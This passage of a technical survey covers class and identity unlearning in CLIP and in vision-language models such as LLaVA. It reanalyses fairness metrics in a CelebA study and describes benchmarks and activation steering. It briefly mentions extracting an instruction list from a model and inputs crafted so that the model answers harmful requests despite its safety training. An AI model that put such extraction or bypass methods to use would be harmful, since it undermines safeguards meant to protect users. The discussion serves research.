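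A folded hard projection also reveals what the operator removed. Because **t**ᵀP = 0, the forget prompt **t** satisfies **t**ᵀ(PA) = 0, and A almost certainly has no such vector. A recipient can find **t** by singular value decomposition, then run a dictionary through the text encoder and look for the prompt whose embedding points the same way. CCUP's softened projection also exposes the class if the original A is public, because comparing the two matrices gives M, which can be inverted to restore the original model.

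### Low-rank updates without pictures

For a single class, PA equals A − **t**(**t**ᵀA), so the correction is a column times a row, which is a rank-one matrix. LoRA's update is also a product of two thin matrices, but gradient descent finds their entries. For a 512 × 512 matrix, a rank-four update has 4,096 adjustable numbers, compared with 262,144 in the full matrix. After training, the operator adds the product to the original matrix, so the model runs at its original speed.

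Kravets and Namboodiri's text-image space adaptation uses no images. Mishra and colleagues describe it as a LoRA method. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, whose first author is also Kravets, says the method adjusts the textual projection weights, the text encoder's counterpart of A. If only these weights change, image embeddings and image-to-image search results stay the same.

Training can move the forget prompt's embedding somewhere harmless, whereas folding P into the text projection would send it to zero. CLIP scales embeddings to length one, so any tiny remainder left by rounding errors would become an arbitrary unit vector. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.95 to the forget prompt would keep 31% of its length, and the scaling would multiply that remainder by about three.

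Mishra and colleagues object that a method based only on text embeddings may misalign the retained classes with their images. The concern is fair, but it applies equally to CCUP, which also computes its matrix from text alone.

Low-rank updates can also change deeper layers. *Recursive CLIP* (2026) builds smaller CLIP models by running the same transformer blocks repeatedly. It tests unlearning with DIET, which attaches LoRA matrices to the blocks of the image encoder and needs no data from the retained classes.

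### Smoothing both encoders on synthetic pictures

The earlier method of Kravets and Namboodiri changes layers throughout both encoders. It builds on the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Foster and colleagues had found that an image classifier forgets pictures if training lowers this ratio around them with enough added noise. For CLIP, the loss on a picture *x* is the average over random noise ε of

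(‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x* + ε)‖ + ‖**t** − φ(*x* + ε)‖) ÷ ‖ε‖

The first distance makes the image encoder treat a picture and its noisy copy alike. The second has a similar effect on the text encoder. It uses the noisy picture in place of a noisy prompt, because words are discrete and a little Gaussian noise can't be added to "toy poodle".

Nothing in this loss pushes pictures away from their prompt, and the second distance even pulls the prompt towards noisy pictures of its own class. Forgetting probably happens because strong noise hides the class, so both the picture and the prompt drift towards the embedding of something generic. The loss would also be zero if CLIP gave every input the same embedding. The result looked much like that when Kravets and Namboodiri let all the parameters vary, with accuracy on the other classes of the same dataset falling from 64.8% to 3.3%.

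The method therefore limits which layers can change and checks after each round whether it can stop:

```
forget(class):
    X = 64 synthetic pictures of the class
    sigma = 0.1; n_image = n_text = 5
    repeat, up to a fixed number of rounds:
        for each x in X:
            average the loss over 25 noisy copies of x
            rank the layers by their mean absolute gradient
            update the top n_image and n_text layers
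        if CLIP labels under 10% of X correctly: stop
        raise sigma (up to 2), n_image (8) and n_text (20)
```

Any layer may change with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, but only the attention layers may change with ResNet-50, because choosing from all layers harmed other classes. The synthetic pictures don't look like the class to a person, but they worked about as well as photographs overall. Everything ran on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

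Without the text term, average accuracy on the forgotten classes fell only from 66.9% to 60.6%, whereas the full method reduced it to 4.6%. This suggests that someone who receives the edited weights might recover part of a forgotten class by pairing the edited image encoder with OpenAI's original text encoder.

The stopping rule can fail in either direction. After one run on the class "revolver", CLIP recognised 1.6% of the synthetic revolvers but 92% of the real ones. For a Bentley saloon, it recognised 92% of the synthetic pictures and 5% of the real ones. Kravets and Namboodiri trace this to how confidently CLIP classifies the synthetic pictures before forgetting. Matching that confidence to the level for real pictures cut recognition of real revolvers to 16%. They suggest generating pictures until CLIP assigns the class a probability of about 0.7 on ResNet-50 or 0.9 on ViT-B/16, but some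 classes need further tuning. Checking the match requires real pictures, or stored probabilities from real pictures, so an operator with neither can't be sure that the class is gone.

### ResNet-50 against ViT-B/16

The table shows the results of using the Lipschitz method to remove three classes together from each dataset, with accuracies in per cent. The three dog breeds removed were Pekinese, toy poodle and Scotch terrier.

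| Dataset | ResNet-50, forget | ResNet-50, retained | ViT-B/16, forget | ViT-B/16, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 59.3 → 9.0 | 51.7 → 50.7 | 67.2 → 25.1 | 58.9 → 58.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 39.7 → 20.0 | 55.8 → 51.9 | 59.5 → 30.0 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| Caltech101 | 83.9 → 12.5 | 85.7 → 86.9 | 97.1 → 49.8 | 93.2 → 92.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 84.8 → 0.0 | 66.1 → 60.9 | 80.7 → 31.0 | 70.5 → 68.0 |

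On every dataset, ViT-B/16 kept far more of the forgotten classes than ResNet-50 did. Forgetting one breed at a time was easier, but ViT-B/16 still kept more, with an average of 14.2% compared with 4.8% for ResNet-50.

Kravets and Namboodiri suggest that self-attention gives the transformer finer-grained representations, which are harder to disentangle. The synthetic pictures may also be worse on ViT-B/16. For "minaret", the synthetic accuracy fell to 3% while the real accuracy only went from 91% to 87%, so the method stopped much too early. But even with photographs, "minaret" ended at 74% and "platypus" at 90%, and one pickup truck stayed at its initial 81%. The difficulty therefore seems to come mostly from combining this loss with this encoder. A cruder loss, which penalised the distances themselves instead of their ratio to the noise, reduced accuracy on the three cars to zero on ViT-B/16,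 but it also lowered accuracy on the other cars by ten points.

The method did better on faces, which are closer to what someone would ask to have deleted. For three celebrities in a set of 105, accuracy on ViT-B/16 fell from 88% to 9%, from 96% to 22% and from 100% to zero, while accuracy on the other faces hardly changed.

Kravets and Namboodiri report that the text-image space adaptation removes a class completely, whichever image encoder CLIP uses. This is plausible because a method that moves prompts doesn't have to undo what an image encoder has learned. CCUP, which also works in the shared space, brought accuracy to zero on both ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 when it removed 40% of the breeds in Stanford Dogs.

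Larger deletions were less clean. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* made CLIP forget all of Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars or Oxford Flowers and measured how much other knowledge it lost on a validation set. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Method | Forget accuracy | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|
| Text-image space adaptation | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| Lipschitz method | 19.1 | 30.5 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 36.2 |
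| SSD | 2.4 | 2.8 |

SalUn and SSD (selective synaptic dampening) both use real pictures. SalUn retrains the weights that matter most to the forget data on random labels, and SSD shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget data than to everything else. The adaptation clearly beats the Lipschitz method here, and it needs no pictures. Mishra and colleagues also found that up to 9% forget accuracy remained when they used the adaptation to remove 40% of the classes in each of four datasets. But SSD did better on both measures, and computing its gradients took only 30 to 90 seconds per dataset, so an operator who has pictures of the unwanted classes has little reason not to use them.

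### When projecting out a class does no harm

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove in *POUR* that projection is the best way to forget a class under neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier trains for a long time on a fixed list of classes. The features of each class gather around one direction, and the *C* directions spread out as evenly as possible. They form a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron, and the cosine between any two directions is −1/(*C* − 1).

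Suppose we project out the direction of class *u*. The inner product of any two retained directions becomes

−1/(*C* − 1) − 1/(*C* − 1)² = −*C*/(*C* − 1)²

and the squared length of each becomes

1 − 1/(*C* − 1)² = *C*(*C* − 2)/(*C* − 1)²

Dividing the first by the second gives a new cosine of −1/(*C* − 2), the cosine for a regular simplex with one fewer class. A tetrahedron, for example, becomes an equilateral triangle. Features of the forgotten class end up at the origin, where they score zero for every label.

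Le and colleagues prove that a regular simplex maximizes the smallest angle between classes. If the features of each class also spread equally in all directions, and the classes are equally common, a classifier that picks the nearest class direction makes the fewest errors possible. The projection thus leaves the retained classes in the best available arrangement.

CLIP's prompts don't meet this condition. For the 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs, every pair would need a cosine of −1/119, but CLIP's class prompts typically have cosines near 0.8. Forgetting some dog breeds harms similar ones because the cosines differ from pair to pair. If every pair had a cosine of 0.8, projecting out one prompt would give every remaining pair a cosine of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and the retained classes would still be equally spaced. CLIP wasn't trained on a fixed list of classes, so nothing in its training would have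 made the cosines equal. Its image embeddings also lie far from their prompts, so the projection doesn't send them to the origin.

For encoders without a classifier, including vision-language models, Le and colleagues propose using the average feature of the forget pictures as the direction. This is risky in CLIP, whose image embeddings all point in similar directions. Haruna and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.929 between the forget and retained means, so projecting out the forget mean would remove 0.929², or 86%, of the retained mean's squared length, far more than projecting out the refusal vector does. Subtracting the average feature of all the pictures first would solve this, and the resulting direction is the refusal vector.

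### Training the encoder to match the projection

POUR's second version, POUR-D, teaches the encoder to produce projected features without a filter. The original encoder *f* followed by P acts as the teacher, and a copy *f*ₛ learns to match it on pictures of the forget class by minimising

‖*f*ₛ(*x*) − P*f*(*x*)‖²

If **v** is the unit vector that P removes, this loss splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

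(*f*ₛ(*x*) · **v**)² + ‖P*f*ₛ(*x*) − P*f*(*x*)‖²

The first part removes the component along **v**, and the second preserves everything else about the picture. If other directions also carry information about the class, as they do in CLIP, POUR-D trains the encoder to preserve that information.

*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* uses only the first part as its projection loss, summed over the classes if there are several to forget. It replaces the second part with the ordinary classification loss on labelled pictures of the retained classes, at half the weight. The training loss then no longer requires the encoder to keep the rest of a forget picture's features, but it doesn't stop the encoder from keeping them.

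The two methods also find **v** differently. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* links each picture to its eight most similar pictures, averages its features with theirs to reduce the influence of odd examples, and takes the class average. It fine-tunes only the last one or two blocks of a vision transformer, for at most three passes through the data, and stops early if the projection loss on held-out forget pictures falls below 0.01. For features of length one, a loss of 0.01 means a typical component of 0.1 along **v**. For closely related classes such as dog breeds, the method also tunes how strongly it projects out each one. Because **v** is again a class average, CLIP's embeddings would need centring here too.

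POUR-D needs only images from the forget set, but nothing in its loss directly protects the retained classes. Le and colleagues found that training on the forget set alone becomes less effective when the classes are poorly separated. They tested POUR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, which are easier cases than dog breeds in CLIP would be.

Both methods change the encoder's features before the last layer, so the recipient can no longer restore the class by swapping one matrix. However, both need real pictures, so the operator loses the advantage of working from just a class name.

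### Training on image-text pairs

*CLIPErase* goes furthest, fine-tuning both encoders on captioned pictures. One loss lowers the similarity of forget pictures to their captions, a second applies CLIP's original training loss to retained pairs, and a third keeps the model's outputs on those pairs close to the original model's. On CIFAR-100, this reduced forget accuracy from 86.1% to zero and raised retained accuracy from 72.9% to 91.0%. Much of that gain probably comes from extra training on the retained classes. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked the right picture first for 22.8% of retained captions before unlearning and 17.7% after.

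Pairs can also specify a target that a single word can't. *CLIPErase* can remove "apple" the fruit while keeping Apple's products, and Zhang et al. use images to forget subgroups within a class. But the operator has to collect examples to forget and examples to retain and, for *CLIPErase*, train for 20 passes through them.

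## Measuring forgetting and utility on three CLIP models

In April 2026, Haruna and colleagues ran prompt erasure, prompt reweighting and the refusal vector on the same photographs of faces. Their study is the most direct evidence on how the three edits compare, but checking its figures against one another undermines several of its conclusions.

### Forgetting "young woman"

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "male" and "young". Haruna and colleagues divided the 19,962 pictures in its test split into 10,331 young women, 4,783 young men, 2,932 old men and 1,916 old women. "Old" means "not labelled young", so the two old groups probably include many middle-aged people. CLIP classified each picture by choosing among four prompts, one per group, and the edits were meant to make it forget "young woman".

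Besides forget accuracy and retained accuracy, Haruna and colleagues use two measures of fairness, and treat lower values of both as better. The demographic parity gap is the difference in accuracy between the best-recognised and worst-recognised groups, including the forgotten group. (Elsewhere, "demographic parity" usually compares how often each group receives a favourable decision.) The redistribution score is the average absolute change in accuracy across the three retained groups.

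The table gives the results for ViT-B/32, in per cent or percentage points. The approximate entries follow from the other figures.

| | Original | Erasure | Reweighting | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 98.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.30 |
| Retained accuracy | 54.54 | 78.57 | 82.75 | about 33 |
| Change for old women | | +71.19 | +69.99 | about 0 |
| Change for old men | | less than +1 | +28.75 | loss |
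| Change for young men | | less than +1 | −14.11 | loss |
| Redistribution score | | 24.03 | 37.62 | 21.47 |
| Demographic parity gap | 72.98 | 96.97 | 95.77 | 53.35 |

Under the refusal vector, the two male groups lost about 64 points between them.

Haruna and colleagues call the pattern "bias redistribution". They argue that forgetting a group moves CLIP's bias to the most similar group instead of neutralising it. They averaged the image embeddings of each group on ViT-B/32 and compared the averages. The cosine similarity was 0.945 between young and old women and 0.935 between young and old men. It was lower between groups of the same age but different gender, at 0.885 for the young and 0.878 for the old. On their account, removing the prompt for young women shifts its probability to old women, the nearest remaining group.

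They conclude that none of the three edits makes CLIP forget completely while keeping it both accurate and fair, and that this conflict comes from the geometry of CLIP's embeddings. Where fairness matters most, they recommend the refusal vector, because it was the only edit that narrowed the parity gap.

### Why old women gained 71 points

Before any edit, CLIP correctly labelled 494 of the 1,916 pictures of old women (25.78%). After erasure, it correctly labelled 1,858. Erasure doesn't change the other labels' scores, so all 1,364 pictures it newly labelled correctly must originally have had "young woman" as their top label and the correct label second.

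The 71 points therefore come from correcting CLIP's earlier mistakes about old women. They would be the same if the test set contained no young women, because erasure uses no images and each group's accuracy depends only on that group's own pictures. The figure does not show accuracy moving from one group to another.

Even as a correction, the gain is less impressive than it looks, because removing "young woman" leaves "old woman" as the only label for women. CLIP can then label an old woman correctly just by recognising that she is a woman, so the 96.97% mostly measures how well it recognises gender. The original 25.78% is a better guide to how well it tells old women from young ones.

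The size of the gain also depends on which group CLIP forgets. If Haruna and colleagues had erased "old woman" instead, they would have found almost no redistribution towards women, even with the same four prompts and embeddings. Young women could have gained at most 1.24 points, because CLIP had mislabelled only 128 of their 10,331 pictures before the erasure.

Reweighting also changed the results for the male groups. Compared with the original classifier, it labelled 843 more old men and 675 fewer young men correctly. Erasing the "young woman" prompt had barely changed either number, so the original classifier had not been mislabelling these old men as "young woman", but probably as "young man".

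A plausible explanation is that "young man" received a larger share of the forget prompt than "old man" did, perhaps because "young man" and the forget prompt both contain the word "young". Its row would then have moved towards a prompt about women and scored lower on pictures of men. As a result, more pictures from both male groups would have been classified as "old man", correctly for old men and incorrectly for young men. Computing the cosines between the prompts would settle this.

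Reweighting's lead over erasure in retained accuracy depends partly on how one averages. The lead is 4.2 points when each group has equal weight, but only about one point when each picture does, because young men, the largest retained group, lost 14.11 points under reweighting. Haruna and colleagues write that both prompt edits left young men nearly unaffected, which is true of erasure but doesn't fit that loss.

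### Where the young women's pictures went

Erasure made CLIP mislabel 10,203 pictures of young women that it had previously labelled correctly. The accuracies do not show which wrong labels those pictures received. The table's figures for erasure would be the same whether CLIP had labelled them all as old women or all as young men.

The paper's only direct evidence is an illustration with one face from each group, in which the young woman's face gets the label "old woman" after either prompt edit. Most other young women's faces probably got that label too. CLIP gave "old woman", the only remaining female label, to 97% of old women, so it presumably recognises the gender of most young women as well.

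The cosines between groups support this guess only indirectly, because they compare pictures with pictures, whereas the classifier compares pictures with prompts. The average picture of a young woman could be closer to the average picture of an old woman and still score higher for "a photo of a young man". The average score of the young women's pictures for each remaining prompt would be a more relevant check. A confusion matrix, which counts how many pictures of each true group received each label, would settle the question.

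It would also reveal a problem that retained accuracy does not measure. If CLIP labelled every young woman an "old woman", it would apply that label to at least 12,189 pictures, of which only 1,858, or 15%, would show old women. If it mislabelled half of the young women this way, the share would still be only about 26%. In a photo service, a search for old women would return mostly young ones, even though accuracy for old women had risen to 97%. This drawback of erasure supports the authors' general concern better than the figure they use for it.

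Networks trained without a class also tend to assign its images to the most similar class, so this shift after unlearning isn't in itself a sign of failure. Besides the cars and trucks discussed earlier, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested networks trained without handwritten eights and others trained without beavers. A detector for threes, based on the network's score for "three", accepted 74.6% of the eights, and a similar detector for shrews accepted 74.9% of the beavers. A CLIP model retrained without images of young women might well label many of them as old women too. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the labels are used.

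### Fairness scores that get worse when forgetting works

When a group is completely forgotten, its accuracy is zero, so the demographic parity gap equals the highest accuracy among the retained groups. The gaps of 96.97 after erasure and 95.77 after reweighting are the accuracies for old women. A classifier that completely forgot young women and classified everyone else correctly would have a gap of 100, the worst possible value.

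The conflict between forgetting, accuracy and fairness therefore follows from how the gap is defined. Once forget accuracy is zero, the gap can narrow only if CLIP gets worse at recognising the group it recognises best. This is true for any model, whatever the geometry of its embeddings.

The refusal vector narrowed the gap to 53.35 points by lowering the best group's accuracy by 34 points. The published figures are consistent only if young women remained the best-recognised group, at 64.30%, which puts the worst group at 64.30 − 53.35 = 10.95%. Old women lost nothing, so the worst group must be one of the two male groups. Few people would call this fair, since the lowest accuracy also fell by 15 points, from 25.78% before the edit. Haruna and colleagues describe the refusal vector as degrading all groups uniformly, but only young women and men lost accuracy.

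Leaving out the forgotten group and looking at the lowest accuracy among the retained groups gives a very different ranking:

| ViT-B/32 | Lowest accuracy of a retained group |
|---|---|
| Original | 25.78% |
| Erasure | at least 41% |
| Reweighting | at least 56% |
| Refusal vector | about 11% |

The two lower bounds come from the averages. After erasure, the two male groups had an average accuracy of about 69.4%, and no group was above 96.97%, so neither male group can have been below 41%. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 56% for reweighting, where the male average was 76.2% and the highest accuracy was 95.77%. By this measure, both prompt edits helped the worst-off retained group, while the refusal vector harmed it.

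The redistribution score has a similar flaw because it counts gains and losses alike. Erasure raised retained accuracy by 24 points and scored 24.03. The refusal vector lowered retained accuracy by about 21 points and scored 21.47, which counts as better. A classifier with no errors on the retained groups would score 45.46, worse than any of the three edits.

Measuring changes against the original model with "young woman" removed from the label list avoids most of this problem. Erasure then scores zero, because it gives the same labels as that baseline. Reweighting scores about 15, which reflects its effect on the boundary between young and old men. Gains and losses should still be reported separately, because an average of their sizes can't show whether an edit helped or harmed.

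### Rankings that change from model to model

Haruna and colleagues base much of their discussion on ViT-B/32, but two of their rankings don't hold on the other models. The gaps in this table are in percentage points.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap, original | 73.0 | 66.9 | 60.8 |
| Parity gap, refusal vector | 53.4 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Prompt edit with higher retained accuracy | reweighting | erasure | erasure |
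| Lowest redistribution score | refusal vector | a prompt edit | a prompt edit |

Reweighting therefore has no general advantage in retained accuracy. Its lead on ViT-B/32 came from the 843 images of old men, and a shift in the boundary between two labels can easily help on one model and hurt on another. An operator who chose reweighting because of the ViT-B/32 result would have lost accuracy on either of the other two models.

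The ranking by redistribution score is no more stable, and it would mean little even if it were. The refusal vector's average loss of about 21 points is close in size to erasure's average gain, so a slightly smaller gain for old women is enough to reverse the order, even though a smaller gain is hardly a reason to prefer erasure.

Other results held on all three models. Both prompt edits brought forget accuracy to zero and raised accuracy for old women by more than 60 points. The refusal vector left forget accuracy between 64% and 71% and lowered retained accuracy by about 21 points. It is therefore the weakest of the three edits for anyone who only needs CLIP to stop using a label. On ViT-B/32, its retained accuracy was about 45 points below erasure's, and CLIP still recognised nearly two thirds of the young women.

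The study used only the four original prompts, so it doesn't test whether the refusal vector also affects prompts outside the list, which would be its main advantage.

### What the three models show about size

The number after the slash in a model's name is the width in pixels of the square patches that the image encoder cuts a picture into. At CLIP's usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 cuts a picture into 49 patches and ViT-B/16 into 196. These two encoders have the same number of layers and nearly the same number of parameters. ViT-L/14 has twice as many layers and almost three times as many parameters, and it also uses smaller patches, 256 per picture.

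The comparison therefore includes only two sizes, and the larger model also has smaller patches than the other two. The parity gap before editing shrank by about six points from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 and by another six from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, so about half of the improvement came with smaller patches and almost no change in size. CCUP's results don't help separate the two effects, because Mishra and colleagues tested it only on ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, where it performed almost identically.

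Haruna and colleagues conclude that the grouping by gender comes from CLIP's training data, not from its architecture. The experiment can't establish this because all three models had the same training data. The prompts and photographs were also the same throughout, and the pictures of women may look more alike than pictures of people of the same age. A better test would keep the architecture fixed and change the training data. In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) used a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million pairs from LAION instead of OpenAI's collection. Running the four prompts on both the LAION and OpenAI versions would need no training.

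The study is also limited to one dataset and one forgotten group, as its authors acknowledge. Young women make up 52% of the test pictures, and the authors expect that forgetting a minority could have quite different effects. In practice, some groups may also make unlearning requests more often than others. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, but it covers models that answer questions about pictures, not CLIP.

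Researchers have compared methods that change CLIP's weights across a wider range of model sizes, with mixed results. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 forget five ImageNet classes one after another. Its method fine-tunes the model on pictures of the forget class and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. When several requests would push a weight in different directions, it keeps only the changes that agree with the dominant direction. The table compares the retained accuracy, in per cent, of this method and gradient ascent.

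| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 | 71.7 |
| Gradient ascent, one class | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Gradient ascent, five classes | 44.0 | 6.0 |
| CATA, five classes | 54.3 | 70.2 |

After unlearning one class with gradient ascent, both models had lost less than two points. After five classes, the smaller model, ViT-B/32, had lost 15 points and the larger one 66. With CATA, the larger model lost only 1.5 points, compared with 5 for the smaller one, but its forgetting was slightly less complete. Its accuracy on a forgotten class was as high as 10%, compared with at most 2% for ViT-B/32. These results show no simple relationship with model size, but a setting that suits a small model may be too strong for a large one, especially when the same model has to handle several requests.

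Cai and colleagues test the widest range of model sizes, from about 150 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Their method computes the gradient once and uses it to change a single layer. On ViT-B/32, it reduced CLIP's accuracy on the celebrities to be forgotten from 73.05% to zero. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 60.12% to 59.96%, and accuracy at naming celebrities in CelebA fell from 61.38% to 58.32%. For the larger models, Cai and colleagues mainly show how forgetting one example celebrity changed the similarities between pictures and names. This shows that the method can work on a large CLIP, but not how the loss of accuracy changes with size.

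*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) properly compares model sizes, though not for CLIP. It trained models of several sizes on a benchmark's data and then made them unlearn part of it. The larger models had memorised more at first, but after unlearning, the measures of forgetting were in a similar range at every size. The larger models performed better on what they were supposed to retain.

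Prompt erasure should follow the same pattern in CLIP. Forget accuracy is zero at any model size, and retained accuracy is the model's ordinary accuracy on the shorter list of prompts, which is usually higher for a larger model. Size could matter more for edits to the image embeddings. However, the loss from the refusal vector was about the same on all three models, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

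### How to measure an edit

Every comparison should include the original model with the forget label deleted from the list, which takes almost no work and is hard to beat. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) tests the equivalent on ordinary image classifiers, where it was feasible to retrain a network without the class. For each method, the paper adds the gap in forget accuracy between that method and the retrained network to the gap in retained accuracy. The table gives these totals in percentage points, and lower is better. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into twenty broader ones.

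| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the class's logit to zero | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| UnAct | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| SSD | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| SSD without labels | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Suppressing the output matched retraining as closely as any method that changes the network's weights. In CLIP, comparing an edit with this baseline separates the edit's effect from the effect of having one fewer label.

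A full measurement runs both the original and the edited model with both label lists:

```
measure(original, edited, X, y, labels, t):
    short = labels without t
    A = confusion(original, X, y, labels)
    B = confusion(original, X, y, short)     # the baseline
    C = confusion(edited, X, y, labels)
    D = confusion(edited, X, y, short)
    return A, B, C, D
```

Here X contains the images, y their true classes and t the label of the forget class. Each call returns a confusion matrix. All four matrices should keep the row for images of the forget class, even when the short list omits that class and the matrix has no column for it.

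Entry (t, t) of C gives forget accuracy. The rest of column t counts the retained pictures that the edited model labels as the forget class. Row t of D shows which labels the forgotten pictures get when the forget label isn't available, and row t of B shows which labels they would have got without the edit.

The difference between B and D isolates the edit's effect on the choice among retained labels. It is zero for erasure. For the refusal vector, it would help explain the large loss of accuracy among men. If their accuracy recovers in D, the model was labeling their pictures "young woman", and deleting that prompt would restore the accuracy. If it doesn't recover, the projection has made the retained labels harder to tell apart, and deleting a prompt won't help.

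From each matrix, the operator should report the accuracy of every retained group and the lowest of these accuracies. It also helps to report, for each label, the share of pictures given that label that belong to it, counting the forgotten pictures too. This would show, for example, whether many of the pictures labeled "old woman" are of young women. If the share is unacceptably low, the operator can add a catch-all prompt or hide the affected label, then measure again.

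Small differences need care. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so each picture changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and the 10% accuracy that remained on one class in the CATA experiment amounts to five pictures. CelebA has far more pictures per group, but its test split shows only about a thousand people, with roughly twenty pictures each. Pictures of the same person tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, so an error bar that treats all 1,916 pictures of old women as independent will be too narrow. Repeatedly sampling people at random, with all their pictures, gives a more realistic error bar.

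CLIP's low starting accuracy for old women may be partly due to the phrase "old woman" in the prompt, which poorly describes a 45-year-old celebrity. Repeating the measurement with "middle-aged woman" or "older woman" would show how much of the 71-point gain depends on the wording.

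## Doing the same in models that write answers

A generative vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. LLaVA, a well-known open example, has an image encoder, a language model, and a small adapter that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. The language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

A model that writes answers has no prompt matrix with one row per class. The closest equivalent is the language model's output layer, which has one row per token. Deleting the row for "Paris" to hide where someone lives would remove the word from every other answer too, and the model could still write "the French capital".

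Editing CLIP's prompts or final projection doesn't change LLaVA-1.5's answers. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, but it takes its image features from a layer before that projection. The operator can instead edit the instruction that accompanies each question, the language model's activations while it answers, or its stored weights.

### A benchmark of invented people

Researchers usually test forgetting in these models on facts about people. For *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) wrote profiles of 500 invented people, with computer-generated faces and details such as home and occupation. They fine-tuned a model on these profiles, then made it forget 5%, 10% or 15% of the people. MLLMU-Bench has questions about the forgotten people, the retained people and 153 real celebrities. It also includes versions of the questions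 about the forgotten people that are reworded and show the face in a different pose.

The questions are multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank or open-ended. ROUGE-L scores answers to the open-ended ones from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer's wording they reproduce in the same order.

Because the model learns about these people through fine-tuning, researchers can repeat the fine-tuning without them and compare the results, a check that isn't feasible for CLIP. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledge Vector Weakening* with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. On two halves of the test data, the model trained on all profiles had ROUGE scores of 0.650 and 0.611 for the 5% of people to be forgotten. The model trained without them still scored 0.556 and 0.567, probably because many answers share standard phrases. Zero is therefore too low a target here,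 as it may be for CLIP.

Multiple-choice accuracy shouldn't fall to zero either. If a question has four options, a model trained without any data about the person will get it right about a quarter of the time.

### Telling the model not to answer

The simplest approach is to add an instruction to every conversation. Liu and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, using a general instruction not to give out private information. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in per cent before and after adding the instruction.

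| People forgotten | LLaVA, forget | LLaVA, retained | Idefics2, forget | Idefics2, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.7 → 46.8 | 46.1 → 43.0 | 53.8 → 45.5 | 46.1 → 45.0 |
| 10% | 49.2 → 48.4 | 46.7 → 46.0 | 54.5 → 46.4 | 47.5 → 44.3 |
| 15% | 51.9 → 49.7 | 48.1 → 47.1 | 54.7 → 45.7 | 46.9 → 43.0 |

On LLaVA, the instruction lowered forget accuracy by at most five points and retained accuracy by up to three. The effect on Idefics2 was larger and more selective, but the 5% row seems to contain a copying error, because the two models' original accuracies match to two decimal places on the retained questions and again on the altered ones.

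Free-form answers changed more. GPT-4o graded their factual accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10, and for LLaVA at 5%, the average grade fell from 6.8 to 4.5 for answers about forgotten people and from 6.4 to 5.4 for answers about retained people.

Liu and colleagues conclude that prompting is less effective than training and ranks last on LLaVA at every forget size. At 5%, however, prompting tied on forget accuracy with KL minimisation, a training method also designed to keep the model's outputs on retained people unchanged. Prompting had higher retained accuracy, at 43.0% compared with 38.8%.

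The test also provides little evidence about instructions written for a specific deletion request. A general privacy instruction names nobody, so it gives the model no basis for treating forgotten people differently from retained ones. A fairer test would use an instruction that lists the people to be forgotten.

Such a list has three problems. When a user uploads a photograph without a name, the model has to recognise the face before it can apply the rule, so the instruction works only if the model still has the knowledge it is supposed to hide. A user who gets the model to repeat its instructions learns who is on the list. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave the instruction out.

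### Steering the model towards a refusal

*MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the language model's activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next while the model processes a question. It leaves the instruction and the weights unchanged. The method adds a "refusal" direction to these vectors when the question concerns a forgotten person, and is designed to add nothing otherwise.

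To find the direction, Ding and colleagues subtract the average activation for inputs that the model answers from the average for inputs that it refuses. Each input pairs a picture with a request. The refused inputs are harmful requests with ordinary pictures. For the answered inputs, the researchers change both the wording and the picture so that the model complies despite its safety training. None of these inputs has to mention the people to be forgotten, so the direction **r** represents refusal in general.

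The next step is to decide when to add **r**. If **h** is the activation at the last token of the question, the edit is

**h** ← **h** + η *f*(**h**)

where η is the strength (λ in the paper). The function *f* should return **r** for questions about forgotten people and zero for questions about retained people. Ding and colleagues make it a linear map, *f*(**h**) = BP**h**.

The matrix P enforces the second condition. It is a null-space projection, like the one used to remove forget prompts in CLIP, but here it removes everything that lies along the activations of the retained questions. P**h** is therefore zero for each of those questions, whatever B is. They then choose B to minimise

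‖BPH_f − R‖² + γ‖BP‖²

where the columns of H_f are the activations of the forget questions and every column of R is **r**. The γ term keeps the map from growing too large.

Since every forget question has the same target, the solution always has a simpler form:

*f*(**h**) = (**a** · **h**) **r**

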